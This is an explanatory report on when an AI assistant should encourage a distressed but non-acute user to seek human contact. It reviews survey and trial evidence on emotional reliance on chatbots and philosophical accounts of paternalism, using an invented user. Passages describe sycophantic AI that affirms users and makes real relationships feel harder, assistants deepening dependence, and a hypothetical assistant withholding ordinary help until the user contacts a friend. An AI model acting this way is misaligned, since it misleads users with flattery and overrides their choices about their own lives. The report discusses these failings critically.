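# When an AI assistant should encourage human contact, and how to do it without paternalism

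## Worrying conversations that are not emergencies

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that people use to look things up, write and get through their work. They are different from apps sold as companions or therapists, but people also tell them about loneliness, low mood, quarrels and exhaustion. An assistant can listen, or it can make a suggestion, which here means anything that points the user towards another person or a service, from asking who else knows to firmly recommending a doctor. A suggestion can bring someone back into contact with people who would help, but if made badly it can seem like a brush-off, or like meddling in the life of an adult who didn't ask for one.

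### What counts as non-acute

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a mental health crisis as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope, often with suicidal thoughts, self-injury or impaired functioning. A non-acute conversation is one that gives reason for concern about the user but shows no sign of imminent danger to anyone. The two can overlap. Someone who cannot get out of bed for grief, for example, may be in crisis by the paper's definition while nobody is in danger. The overlap is large in practice. Of 53 people who gave written accounts of turning to a chatbot in what they called a crisis, only four described active suicidal thinking at the time, while 40% had turned to it because of trouble in a relationship, such as a partner's infidelity or a family fight. A conversation that has been non-acute so far can also become acute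 with a single message.

Dana is an invented user who fits the definition. Her relationship ended three weeks ago. Since then she has talked to an assistant every night, at first to get help wording a message about who keeps the furniture, and later about everything else. She sleeps badly and has stopped answering her friends. Each of these things is ordinary after a breakup, and nothing she has typed hints at suicidal thinking or danger from anyone else. Still, a friend who knew all of this would probably worry. None of her friends does, because she has given the full account only to the assistant.

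The fairly settled rule for users in danger is to give them a hotline number. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI describes training its models to direct people to professional resources such as crisis helplines when a conversation turns to suicide or self-harm. In the United States that usually means 988, the national crisis line. The rule makes sense when the next few hours matter most and the user may have nobody else to contact, but neither is true of Dana. Her conversations would not trigger the rule, and a designer who lowered the threshold until they did would be sending her to a stranger while her friends' messages sit unanswered on her phone. A hotline number also doesn't settle the hard questions in her case, which are whether the assistant should bring up other people tonight at all and what she could say to her friends after three weeks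 of silence.

Giving someone only a helpline number may do little, even in a crisis. None of the 53 people in the study by Ajmani and colleagues reported contacting a helpline after the chat, including those whose chatbot kept recommending one. One wrote of getting frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and then went to sleep. Helplines themselves do reduce immediate risk for people who use them, as the same researchers note. The sample is also skewed, because it leaves out people who called a helpline instead of opening a chatbot.

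### How common these conversations are

Published figures look very inconsistent because they are shares of different things. Pollsters count people, while companies mostly count conversations or messages in their own logs, and one person can produce hundreds of either.

The most reliable estimate of how many people use chatbots for emotional support comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in ten said they do. About half of adults use chatbots, so this is roughly one in five chatbot users. Among all adults under 30, including those who don't use chatbots, the share is also one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

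Higher figures mostly come from asking a wider question or surveying a narrower group. KFF, a US health policy organisation, found in February and March 2026 that 16% of adults had used AI in the past year for mental health information or advice, which includes people who only looked something up. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had sought such help from it, as had almost half of those in severe distress. These are shares of AI users, not of the whole population. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), gives a figure of 27% of adult internet users, but this includes people who chat with an AI for amusement. Half of that 27% say they talk through personal problems or feelings with it, which is 13 or 14% of internet users and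 again close to Pew's figure.

*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, 2026) reports the highest figure, with 35% of 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 using AI tools at least weekly for mental health concerns. Respondents were members of a commercial online panel who had accepted an invitation to a survey about seeking help, and a third of them screened positive for moderate to severe depression or anxiety, so the figure can't be generalized to all adults. It is still informative about people like Dana. Nearly 60% of the sample named family among those they usually turn to, and almost as many named friends.

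Shares of conversations are much smaller. Anthropic, which makes Claude, estimates that 2.9% of Claude conversations are "affective", meaning that emotional or psychological needs lead the person to a personal exchange with the assistant. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites this estimate. Anthropic's later analysis, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), covered about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, users asked for guidance on what to do in their own lives, and 12% of those requests, or about 0.7% of all the conversations, concerned relationships. Guidance also includes careers and credit card debt, so the 6% does not mean that emotional support has doubled.

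The units for the crisis figures are also different: weekly users and messages. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have a conversation with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. With the 800 million weekly users that Ajmani and colleagues cite, that would be 1.2 million people a week. The estimate for messages is 0.05%, but its definition is broader and includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show signs of possible psychosis or mania.

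Dana would probably not appear in any of these crisis counts. OpenAI's categories cover depression only in its most acute form, through the work on suicide, and they exclude a breakup with bad sleep unless her attachment to the assistant becomes the concern. Nobody has published a count of worrying but non-acute conversations, so their share of the roughly 3% that involve emotional support is unknown.

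### Why people confide in an assistant

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people commonly start getting emotional support from AI by accident, during an ordinary task. For example, a worker asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about the colleague. Part of their evidence is an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not set out to find one. That community is unusual, but the same thing could plausibly happen with general assistants, because people can bring practical questions and grief to the same chat.

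An assistant is also available when other people are not, such as at two in the morning or just after a quarrel with the person one would usually talk to. "I don't have any support besides my boyfriend," explained one person who wrote to Ajmani and colleagues, and the boyfriend was the problem. Dana's breakup has likewise cut her off from the person she used to tell things to. Anthropic also found users telling Claude that they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional.

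Telling another person can also be hard. In the Elon survey, 39% of those who use AI for social or personal purposes had told it things they would not tell other people. One wrote of hiding depression from everyone else: "I put on a fake smile so my friends and family don't worry." But among everyone in the survey who used AI for these purposes, 59% said they would in general rather talk to friends and family and 11% chose AI, the Imagining the Digital Future Center reports. Most of the rest valued both about equally.

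The most detailed evidence on this downside comes from Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*. They read Reddit posts about AI and mental distress, then turned the themes into a survey of 202 US adults recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. All of them had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had had a recent mental health concern, ranging from symptoms of a diagnosed condition to suicidal thoughts. As a group, they were much sicker than people like Dana. About half (51.5%) had had suicidal thoughts within the year, and 43.1% scored in the range for serious distress on a standard scale.

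Most respondents (71.3%) were seeing a therapist or taking psychiatric medication, and only 15.3% had gone the whole year without professional help. Their most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62.4%), which was also the reason most often ranked as most important (17.8%). Fear of judgement or misunderstanding came second (53.0%), while cost (30.7%) and waiting time (29.2%) were much less common. Only 40.1% said they had no one they trusted to talk to, so many of those who worried about being a burden did have someone and were trying to protect them. Another 27.7% thought their concern was not serious enough for professional help, a reason that is probably even more common among people in non-acute trouble.

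The 2026 survey's list offered more interpersonal reasons than practical ones, as Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge. When Ajmani and colleagues let people explain in their own words, 33% feared judgement, 32% had no professional or peer they could reach at the time, and 26% did not want to be a burden. Their respondents were also poorer, with a third living on household incomes under $30,000. Lack of access probably matters more than the 2026 survey suggests. But fears of being judged or being a burden were prominent in both studies, and giving someone a phone number does not remove them.

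### What the assistant can aim for

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six possible replies to a user who says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to. Three replies kept the assistant engaged with the person, and three showed crisis resources or handed the person over to a human. The favourite reply acknowledged the user and then showed standard crisis resources. Participants disagreed about immediately connecting the user to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

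The researchers scored each participant by subtracting the average rank of the three resource or handover replies from the average rank of the three engaging replies. Rank 1 is best, so a positive score means a preference for escalation, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. So the people most likely to need escalation were close to indifferent between it and more conversation. The question was hypothetical and about suicide, so the +1.30 does not mean that people in Dana's position want an assistant to refer them elsewhere when they talk about a breakup.

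Another result from the survey is more relevant to her. Most participants (89.1%) had had an assistant suggest professional or crisis support, but those suggestions showed no detectable link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association) or a trusted person (0.91). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00). The suggestions may not have caused that contact, since someone who talks about a sister is more likely to be asked "could you call your sister?" and also more likely to call her anyway. The survey questioned participants only once and relied on their memory, so it can't separate these explanations.

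Ajmani and colleagues go furthest in saying what an assistant should try to do. Besides gathering 53 written accounts through the charity Mental Health America in May and June 2025, they interviewed 16 experts, six of them clinicians and the rest advocates for particular communities. They treat opening the chatbot as a form of help-seeking, meaning turning to someone or something else for support, and they describe the user's readiness to act using stages from behaviour-change psychology. In contemplation, the person sees a problem but is not ready to act. In preparation, the person builds up the means and the courage to act. They define action as contact with another person, such as a therapy session or a real talk with a friend. They conclude that a responsible assistant raises the user's readiness to take a positive step while calming any intention to do harm. The experts gave modest examples,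 such as listing people in the user's life who might be supportive or practising the conversation beforehand.

After the chat, 18% of the 53 respondents had talked to a friend, relative or other peer, 20% had sought professional care, and 22% had used a coping technique that the chatbot suggested. It isn't possible to tell whether the chatbot caused any of this, because the study had no comparison group or transcripts, and four in five respondents were satisfied with the exchange they chose to describe. Several of the researchers also work at Microsoft, which has its own assistant. The argument for readiness as a goal is based more on the experts' judgement and the visible failure of giving people only a helpline number than on measured results.

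They wrote the goal for crises, but it suits non-acute conversations better than the hotline rule does, because it does not depend on anyone being in danger. By that standard, Dana has made progress if she works out one night which friend she could face answering, even if she sends nothing until the weekend.

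## What contact with people adds and what assistant use replaces

Getting closer to answering a friend is progress only if the friend is likely to do Dana some good that another night with the assistant would not. This isn't obvious, because the assistant is patient and always available, and Shi and colleagues note that people often rate AI replies as more supportive than human ones. Encouraging contact makes sense if other people can give her something an assistant can't, or if her nightly conversations are replacing contact she would otherwise have had, which researchers call displacement. Several randomized trials now bear on these possibilities, and most of the effects they find are small.

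### A supportive chatbot against a random student

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues compared texting a chatbot with texting a person in a trial published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026. Their university, UBC, describes the trial in *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another first-year student they did not know, texting a chatbot named Sam, or writing one sentence about their day. The students filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire before the start and again on day 15.

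In an interview with Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better*, Li says the team designed Sam to act like an ideal friend, one that listens, asks follow-up questions and remembers details such as last week's barbecue. When the researchers had a language model rate about 2,000 of the daily conversations, Sam scored well above the human partners on empathy. Yet only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam was no better than the one-sentence journal at reducing loneliness. It did reduce negative mood compared with journaling, and Li likens it to a painkiller that dulls the symptom for a while.

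Li's explanation is that support has to go both ways. Students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a human partner, so they received care but had little chance to give it. A fellow student can also invite you to something. The chat rooms stayed open for a week after the trial, and 33% of the human pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of the students who had Sam and 3% of those who kept a journal. The psychologist Nicholas Epley, quoted in Fortune (2026) on chatbots and loneliness, suggests instead that talking to a chatbot doesn't make people feel that somebody knows them.

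The trial has weaknesses that matter for Dana. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which may have given them an advantage over Sam, and that most of the students were not very lonely to begin with. The partners were also both new to the university and short of friends. Dana already has friends, and her difficulty is going back to them after three weeks of silence, which nobody in the trial had to do. The researchers caution that the result does not mean that chatbots are harmful, and that more isolated people, such as some elderly adults, might benefit from one.

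### Chatbots compared with word games and politics

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested whether talking to a chatbot harms people's social lives by comparing it with a harmless pastime. They randomly assigned 183 US adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, an app sold as a companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. By the end, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with one's social life) or how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships.

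This result is only partly reassuring because the trial was small. Seventy-eight people finished in the chatbot group and 77 in the other, and a standard power calculation suggests that a trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely people in a group differ from one another, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small.) The trial could easily have missed a small effect.

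One difference did appear on days 7 and 14, when the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, against 1.5 for the people who played word games). The difference was gone by day 21. Chatting may have made people feel more sociable or reminded them of what they were missing, but the results don't show which.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial of a general-purpose model. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to Llama 3.1, an open model, for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers changed the model's internal activity to make it behave more or less like a friend. They also randomly assigned people to talk about either emotional and personal matters or UK policy debates.

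Friendlier models made no detectable difference to loneliness and social connection, or to depression, anxiety and general well-being. The topic had a tiny effect, with people who talked about emotional matters finishing with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who talked about policy. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 people who held only one conversation, at the start of the month. Relative to them, people who talked about emotional matters were no better or worse off, while those who talked about policy had improved a little. The researchers therefore suspect that the emotional conversations did no damage but used up time that could have gone to something better. The comparison with the single-conversation group is weaker, because they did not randomize people between the month of conversations and the single one.

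But the emotional conversations made people rely more on the model. Kirk and colleagues measured this by asking whether participants wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. In the first week, participants who discussed emotional matters scored 7 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who discussed policy, and by the fourth week the gap was 10 points. Meanwhile, their helpfulness ratings for the conversations declined. Someone like Dana could similarly keep coming back every night even if the conversations no longer helped her much.

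### Two weeks without AI

None of those trials measured displacement directly. To do that, researchers have to take the assistant away from people who already use it and see whether they turn to other people instead. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 ChatGPT users in the United States who used it for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for conversations on other devices.

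Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. If the groups started out equal, a randomly chosen person who had given up AI for two weeks would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the one-day group roughly 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The two-week group also saw people in person more often (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more social support (0.10). Time spent socializing rose too, and the difference grew over the two weeks, but on average it was not statistically significant. General well-being, emotional state and hours worked did not detectably change. Two weeks after the trial, when people were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 among the 442 who answered a follow-up survey.

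This result is surprising because most of what people gave up was practical help. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. In written answers at the end, some people described turning to others for things they would normally have used AI for, such as asking family members for recipes or talking through ideas with colleagues (7.7% of responses). Others had sought out more conversation (18.8%) or had more free time and fewer distractions (9.2%).

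Dana's first request, for help with a message about furniture, shows how this could work. Three weeks ago she might have sent the draft to a friend instead, who would then have known about the breakup. Because the assistant did the job well, that conversation with a friend never happened.

The trial has several weaknesses. Everyone in it had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial left out people who were unwilling to. Participants knew which group they were in, and those giving up AI for two weeks may have made an extra effort to see people. More of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey (26% against 14%), though an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. The bonus for complying was $80 in the two-week group and less than $6 in the one-day group. Because the researchers blocked all AI use at once, the trial can't show whether emotional conversations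 displace more or less contact than requests for recipes.

Observational studies cover longer periods and heavier use, but they make it harder to tell cause from effect. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with the chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers interpreted this as chatbots displacing time with people. But they measured chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, so having less contact with people could have led to more chatbot use. For example, someone whose relationship has ended may turn to a chatbot because they see fewer people and have more evenings to fill.

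The same problem affects a finding in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. People who spent longer were lonelier and socialized less at the end, even after allowing for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. The researchers randomized what people talked about and whether they typed or spoke, but people chose how long to spend.

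### Whom people say they would turn to

Displacement could also happen more slowly, if good experiences with an assistant change whom people think of first when something goes wrong. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, and their main evidence is another result from the same 28-day trial. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among participants assigned to personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those assigned to open-ended conversation, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those who discussed impersonal subjects, such as how historical events shaped technology.

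The trial had no group without a chatbot, so its overall trends in loneliness are hard to interpret. That matters less for the shift in preference, because the people who discussed impersonal subjects used the same assistant over the same month. Something about the personal conversations probably changed people's preferences, but it is less clear whether the conversations did people any harm. Fang and colleagues found that the personal group ended up slightly lonelier than the open-ended group, by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but also slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

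Even one conversation with an AI can change where people say they would seek help. *A brief therapeutic conversation with AI* reports two experiments in which 1,175 people described a personal challenge for which they might seek guidance. The researchers instructed GPT-4 Turbo to act as a psychotherapist and practical problem-solver for some participants and as a neutral interviewer for the others. People in the therapy group felt better about their problem, were more willing to use AI for therapy in future and were less willing to see a human therapist.

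This result may have a milder explanation than an assistant drawing people away from professional care. The paper's full title refers to intentions to "exclusively" seek human therapy, so some of the change may come from people who would now use both a therapist and an assistant. People who feel better about a problem also have less reason to take it to a therapist. That is a good outcome for many everyday problems, but a bad one if the relief wears off and they remain reluctant to seek therapy. Intentions measured right after a chat can't show which happens.

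The effect of assistant use also depends on how the assistant behaves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI, which actively agreed with users and affirmed their reasoning, with a neutral one, which gave several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two and then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected that making the other person understand would take more effort (by 0.18 standard deviations) and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the situation enough (by 0.26).

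The researchers then ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom had twelve conversations with an AI about personal dilemmas. The sycophantic version left people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral one did (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Its users came to feel almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, which fits poorly with Epley's view that chatbots can't make people feel known. It seems people can feel understood by an AI without becoming less lonely.

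Time spent with other people did not differ between the two groups, so over three weeks people's advice-seeking preferences and satisfaction changed but their behaviour did not. This is a reason not to treat Shi and colleagues' percentages as a forecast of how many conversations with friends will disappear, and they warn that stated preferences may not match behaviour. The study is also encouraging for designers, since both groups used an AI and the only difference was its habit of agreeing. If Dana's assistant stopped telling her that she was right about everything, her friends might seem less like hard work, even if the assistant never mentioned them.

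### When the assistant helps and people don't

A sceptic could accept all of these results and still doubt that they justify an assistant bringing up friends. The clearest average effects are around 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects add up when hundreds of millions of people use the same systems. That is a good reason for a company or a regulator to care, but a weaker reason to tell a particular person to call somebody, because most people could gain nothing even when the average effect is 0.1.

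Nearly all the evidence also depends on self-reports. This is unavoidable for loneliness, which is a feeling, but not for counts of people met or hours spent socializing. Those reports may be biased, because someone who knows that a study is about giving up AI might remember a chat with a neighbour that they would otherwise have forgotten.

Some people also benefit from talking to an assistant. The therapy-style conversations helped people with the problem they brought, and Sam improved students' mood. Trials that compare a chatbot with a willing student don't apply to people who can't reach anyone else, because their choice is between the assistant and nothing. Often cost is part of the reason they can't. *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (Park, Brown and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,155 students and 651 US adults. On average, they expected more emotional support and more personal treatment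 from a therapist, but saw AI as cheaper and easier to reach. "See a therapist" is a poor suggestion for some of the people who most want to, because they can't afford it, though that doesn't make an AI as good as a therapist.

Contact with people can also make things worse. The trials provide little evidence about this because they put participants in touch with random fellow students, who had no history with them and no stake in their quarrels. Real confidants sometimes have both. One person in the study by Ajmani and colleagues had no support except the boyfriend they were in trouble with. Suggesting that someone talk things over with a controlling or violent partner could be dangerous. Someone whose parent responds to their low mood with contempt may learn not to mention it again. Among the people who gave up AI for two weeks, 8.8% of the written answers described social interactions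 that had become worse or were mixed, 41.5% described improvement, and 42.3% described little or no change.

A kind listener can also do harm by joining in the brooding. Psychologists use the term co-rumination for two friends repeatedly going over the same problem and dwelling on how bad it feels. Amanda Rose, who introduced the term in 2002, found that children and adolescents who did more of it had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. A friend who wants to analyse Dana's former partner's messages with her every evening might be good company and still keep her awake. An assistant can do the same at any hour and for as long as she continues, whereas a friend will eventually want to talk about something else. Dana may have been co-ruminating with her assistant for three weeks.

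### A modest default

The evidence supports a modest default in favour of contact. In one randomized trial, contact with a person reduced loneliness, but contact with a very supportive chatbot did not. In another, people who stopped using AI saw more of each other. Both results concern loneliness, however. Neither trial found a lasting cure for depression or was designed to study grief after a breakup. An assistant can reasonably ask about a user's friends without proof that talking to them will help that user. It should drop the idea when the user describes someone who frightens or belittles them.

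This default doesn't justify telling Dana that any friend would be better for her than the assistant. The trials compared averages, and the assistant knows only what she has typed about her friends. It also doesn't justify cutting a conversation short to push her towards people. The conversations did little measurable harm in the trials, and giving up AI for two weeks is very different from being turned away at midnight by an assistant she had started to confide in.

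The evidence also doesn't support constant reminders. In the 28-day trial, automated classifiers labeled 23% of the messages from the text version of ChatGPT as reminding users of the value of human connection, and 15% as suggesting a social activity. The voice versions did this less. Yet for the same amount of use, people in the text group ended the trial slightly lonelier than those who spoke to ChatGPT. The researchers did not vary the reminders separately, so this doesn't mean that reminders backfire, but more frequent reminders weren't enough to make the text group less lonely than the voice groups.

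None of these trials compared an assistant that encourages contact with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. The case for encouraging contact is therefore indirect. It rests on evidence that contact seems to help somewhat and that assistants seem to replace a little of it. That evidence is enough to justify having Dana's assistant ask about the friends whose messages she hasn't answered, and keep talking with her if she would rather not say.

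## When a suggestion becomes paternalistic

Dana is an adult who asked for help with a message about furniture. She never asked anyone to take an interest in her friendships, and an assistant that brings them up is acting on a view about how she ought to live. Critics would call that paternalism, which means interfering with or managing a person's choices for their own good, against or without regard to their will. Philosophers have argued about paternalism since the nineteenth century, mostly about laws and doctors, but their distinctions also help in deciding what an assistant may do.

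### Compelling and persuading

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may interfere with people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. He ruled out compelling people for their own good, but he allowed reasoning with them, persuading them and even entreating them.

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, points out that Mill's remarks support two accounts of paternalism, as interference with a person's liberty (their ability to act as they want) or with their rational will (their capacity to weigh reasons and decide). The accounts lead to different conclusions when nobody loses any freedom. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, gives the example of Angus, who is trying to quit smoking but gives in whenever he sees his favourite brand. Every morning his brother Malcolm secretly buys every carton of it in the local shops. Angus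 has lost no right or liberty, but Malcolm has treated him like a child by acting behind his back instead of talking to him. Most of the hard cases for assistants are like this one, because a chatbot can't force anybody to do anything.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the actor believes it will make them better off. His clear cases of interference include threatening force, lying, withholding information the person has a right to, and imposing requirements or conditions.

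Most suggestions don't meet the first condition. Dworkin thinks a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy, and the question "have you told anyone else about this?" seems no more intrusive. Dana can ignore it. Cholbi, whose account centers on the rational will, reaches a similar result. Someone who offers reasons in the sincere hope of persuading another person shows at least minimal confidence in that person's ability to weigh them, so the charge of paternalism usually fails.

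The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished hard paternalism from soft paternalism, which allows interference only when a choice may not be voluntary or informed. Mill had imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wanted to. A hard paternalist might stop him even if he knew. Nothing suggests that Dana's decision to leave her friends' messages unanswered for another night is involuntary or uninformed, so soft paternalism would not justify interfering with it.

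### When giving reasons is an insult

Seana Shiffrin proposed a broader definition in 2000, which *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll, 2018) quotes in full. On her account, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement or agency for someone else's, in matters that are legitimately the other person's to control, because they regard their own as superior. They needn't use force or even want to help. Shiffrin thinks this insults the other person's agency, but Cholbi also credits her with the point that openly offering reasons usually avoids the charge of paternalism.

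Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of their ability to recognize or weigh those reasons, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a decision that is theirs to make. Timing and tone matter as well as content. Cholbi, who accepts the argument, describes someone who floods another person with reasons while subtly pressing for a quick decision. Each reason might be sound, but the listener has no chance to work out what they support when taken together.

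Suppose Dana writes that she knows hiding from everyone is making things worse, and the assistant replies that isolation can make low mood worse. The reply is true and kindly meant, but it repeats what she just said as if she couldn't have worked it out herself. This may partly explain why some users feel infantilized by referrals that seem harmless to their designers.

Other philosophers disagree with Tsai about where the fault lies. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts that persuasion can be disrespectful but argues that it is wrong when it goes against the person's will. On that account, a designer would worry less about what a suggestion implies about Dana and more about whether she has made clear that she doesn't want it. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, thinks Tsai's examples depend on things separate from persuasion itself, such as an "authoritative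 air" that leaves the other person no room to argue back. The disagreement matters less to a designer than to a philosopher, because every reply from an assistant has some tone and comes at some point in a conversation.

Fox doubts that paternalism involves any special insult. He thinks it is ordinary disrespect, softened and partly excused by genuine concern for the other person. An assistant may not have that excuse, because it is unclear whether it has any concern for Dana, and she can't inspect the motives of the company that trained it. But Fox also thinks disrespect hurts more when it threatens a relationship we value, so a clumsy remark from an assistant might hurt Dana less than the same remark from her mother.

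Groll's idea of authorization is the most useful one for deciding what an assistant may bring up. He argues that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely, or overridingly, for their own good, and that anyone else needs authorization to do so. He explains that this authorization is usually implicit, as it is for presents and surprise parties, which makes the rule less extreme than it sounds. Dana plausibly authorizes an assistant to say something about her friends by telling it that she can't face them, but a request to reword a sentence about a sofa doesn't authorize this.

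### The defence of nudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend the use of nudges, which they define as any feature of the way choices are presented that predictably changes what people do without ruling out an option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A cafeteria might put fruit at eye level, or an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein call this approach "libertarian paternalism" because it leaves every option open while aiming at people's own good as they themselves see it.

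They also argue that nobody can avoid influencing choices, because the cafeteria has to put the food somewhere. An assistant also has to end its reply to Dana somehow, and any ending will influence what she does. If it asks what her former partner said next, she will probably keep typing. A question about one of her friends might lead her to think about that friend, and a reply with no question makes it a little easier for her to go to bed.

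Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, adds that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons, since they might know best how to live their own lives. Some critics think the word "paternalism" then adds very little. Dworkin suggests that "benevolence" could replace it with no important loss. *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5* similarly complains that Thaler's usage covers even a friendly warning. It lists the criteria that Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman use in their book *Escaping Paternalism* to identify the troubling cases, including whether the person invited the intervention and whether it is voluntary. Dana invited a conversation but may not have invited advice.

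The objections to nudging are more serious when people don't know what is influencing them. Dworkin describes an experiment in which researchers hung a painting of eyes above an office coffee pot. Workers paid for their coffee more often, but most of those questioned either hadn't noticed the painting or hadn't connected it with paying. For such cases, he considers the limited principle that a nudge reduces someone's autonomy if, on learning of it, they would reject its influence and it would stop working. But nudges may not need to be secret to work. In a study of end-of-life care that he cites, a default option worked just as well when the researchers explained why they had chosen it.

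Another objection is that many nudges work by exploiting poor reasoning. Automatic pension enrolment succeeds largely because people tend to stay with whatever they already have. They end up with a pension, but their habit of going along with defaults is as strong as before. If an assistant got Dana to text a friend by making that the easiest button to press, she might be no readier to do it on her own next time. Ajmani and colleagues think an assistant should build that readiness.

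Critics also call nudges manipulative, but philosophers don't agree on what manipulation is, and ordinary judgements of it are unreliable. Dworkin cites experiments in which people on the left supported nudges when the examples had liberal aims and opposed the same nudges when the examples had conservative aims, while people on the right did the reverse. A designer therefore can't settle whether a reply is manipulative just by asking users, because some of them will answer according to whether they like its aim.

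### Four ways to cross the line

An assistant acts paternalistically if it withholds help until the user complies. In a similar case from Groll, Fatima is losing her hearing and wants to go to a very loud concert. She can only get there in her friend Rob's car, so he hides his keys. Rob doesn't owe her the use of his car, but Groll argues that he still wrongs her, because he acts for her good without caring whether she wants him to. A company may likewise owe Dana no help with her furniture message, but if its assistant refuses to draft the message until she has contacted a friend, it is using that help as leverage. She might comply, but only to get the draft, which is a poor reason to contact a friend.

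An assistant still doesn't have to do everything a user asks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with assistants, gives sample replies in which the assistant sets a boundary, such as "I'm not comfortable being the one to decide this for you". Dana loses nothing she is entitled to if an assistant won't decide whether she should take her partner back, as long as it will still talk the decision through with her. Answering every question with only the name of a service is much closer to paternalism.

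Repeating what the user plainly knows is a milder fault, but probably a more common one. The first time an assistant mentions friends, it might reasonably assume that Dana hasn't considered them tonight. A fourth mention makes sense only if she didn't understand the first three. Designers can miss this when they judge replies one at a time, because each reminder looks fine by itself. An assistant with no record of earlier conversations can make the same mistake every night, even if its instructions don't tell it to nag.

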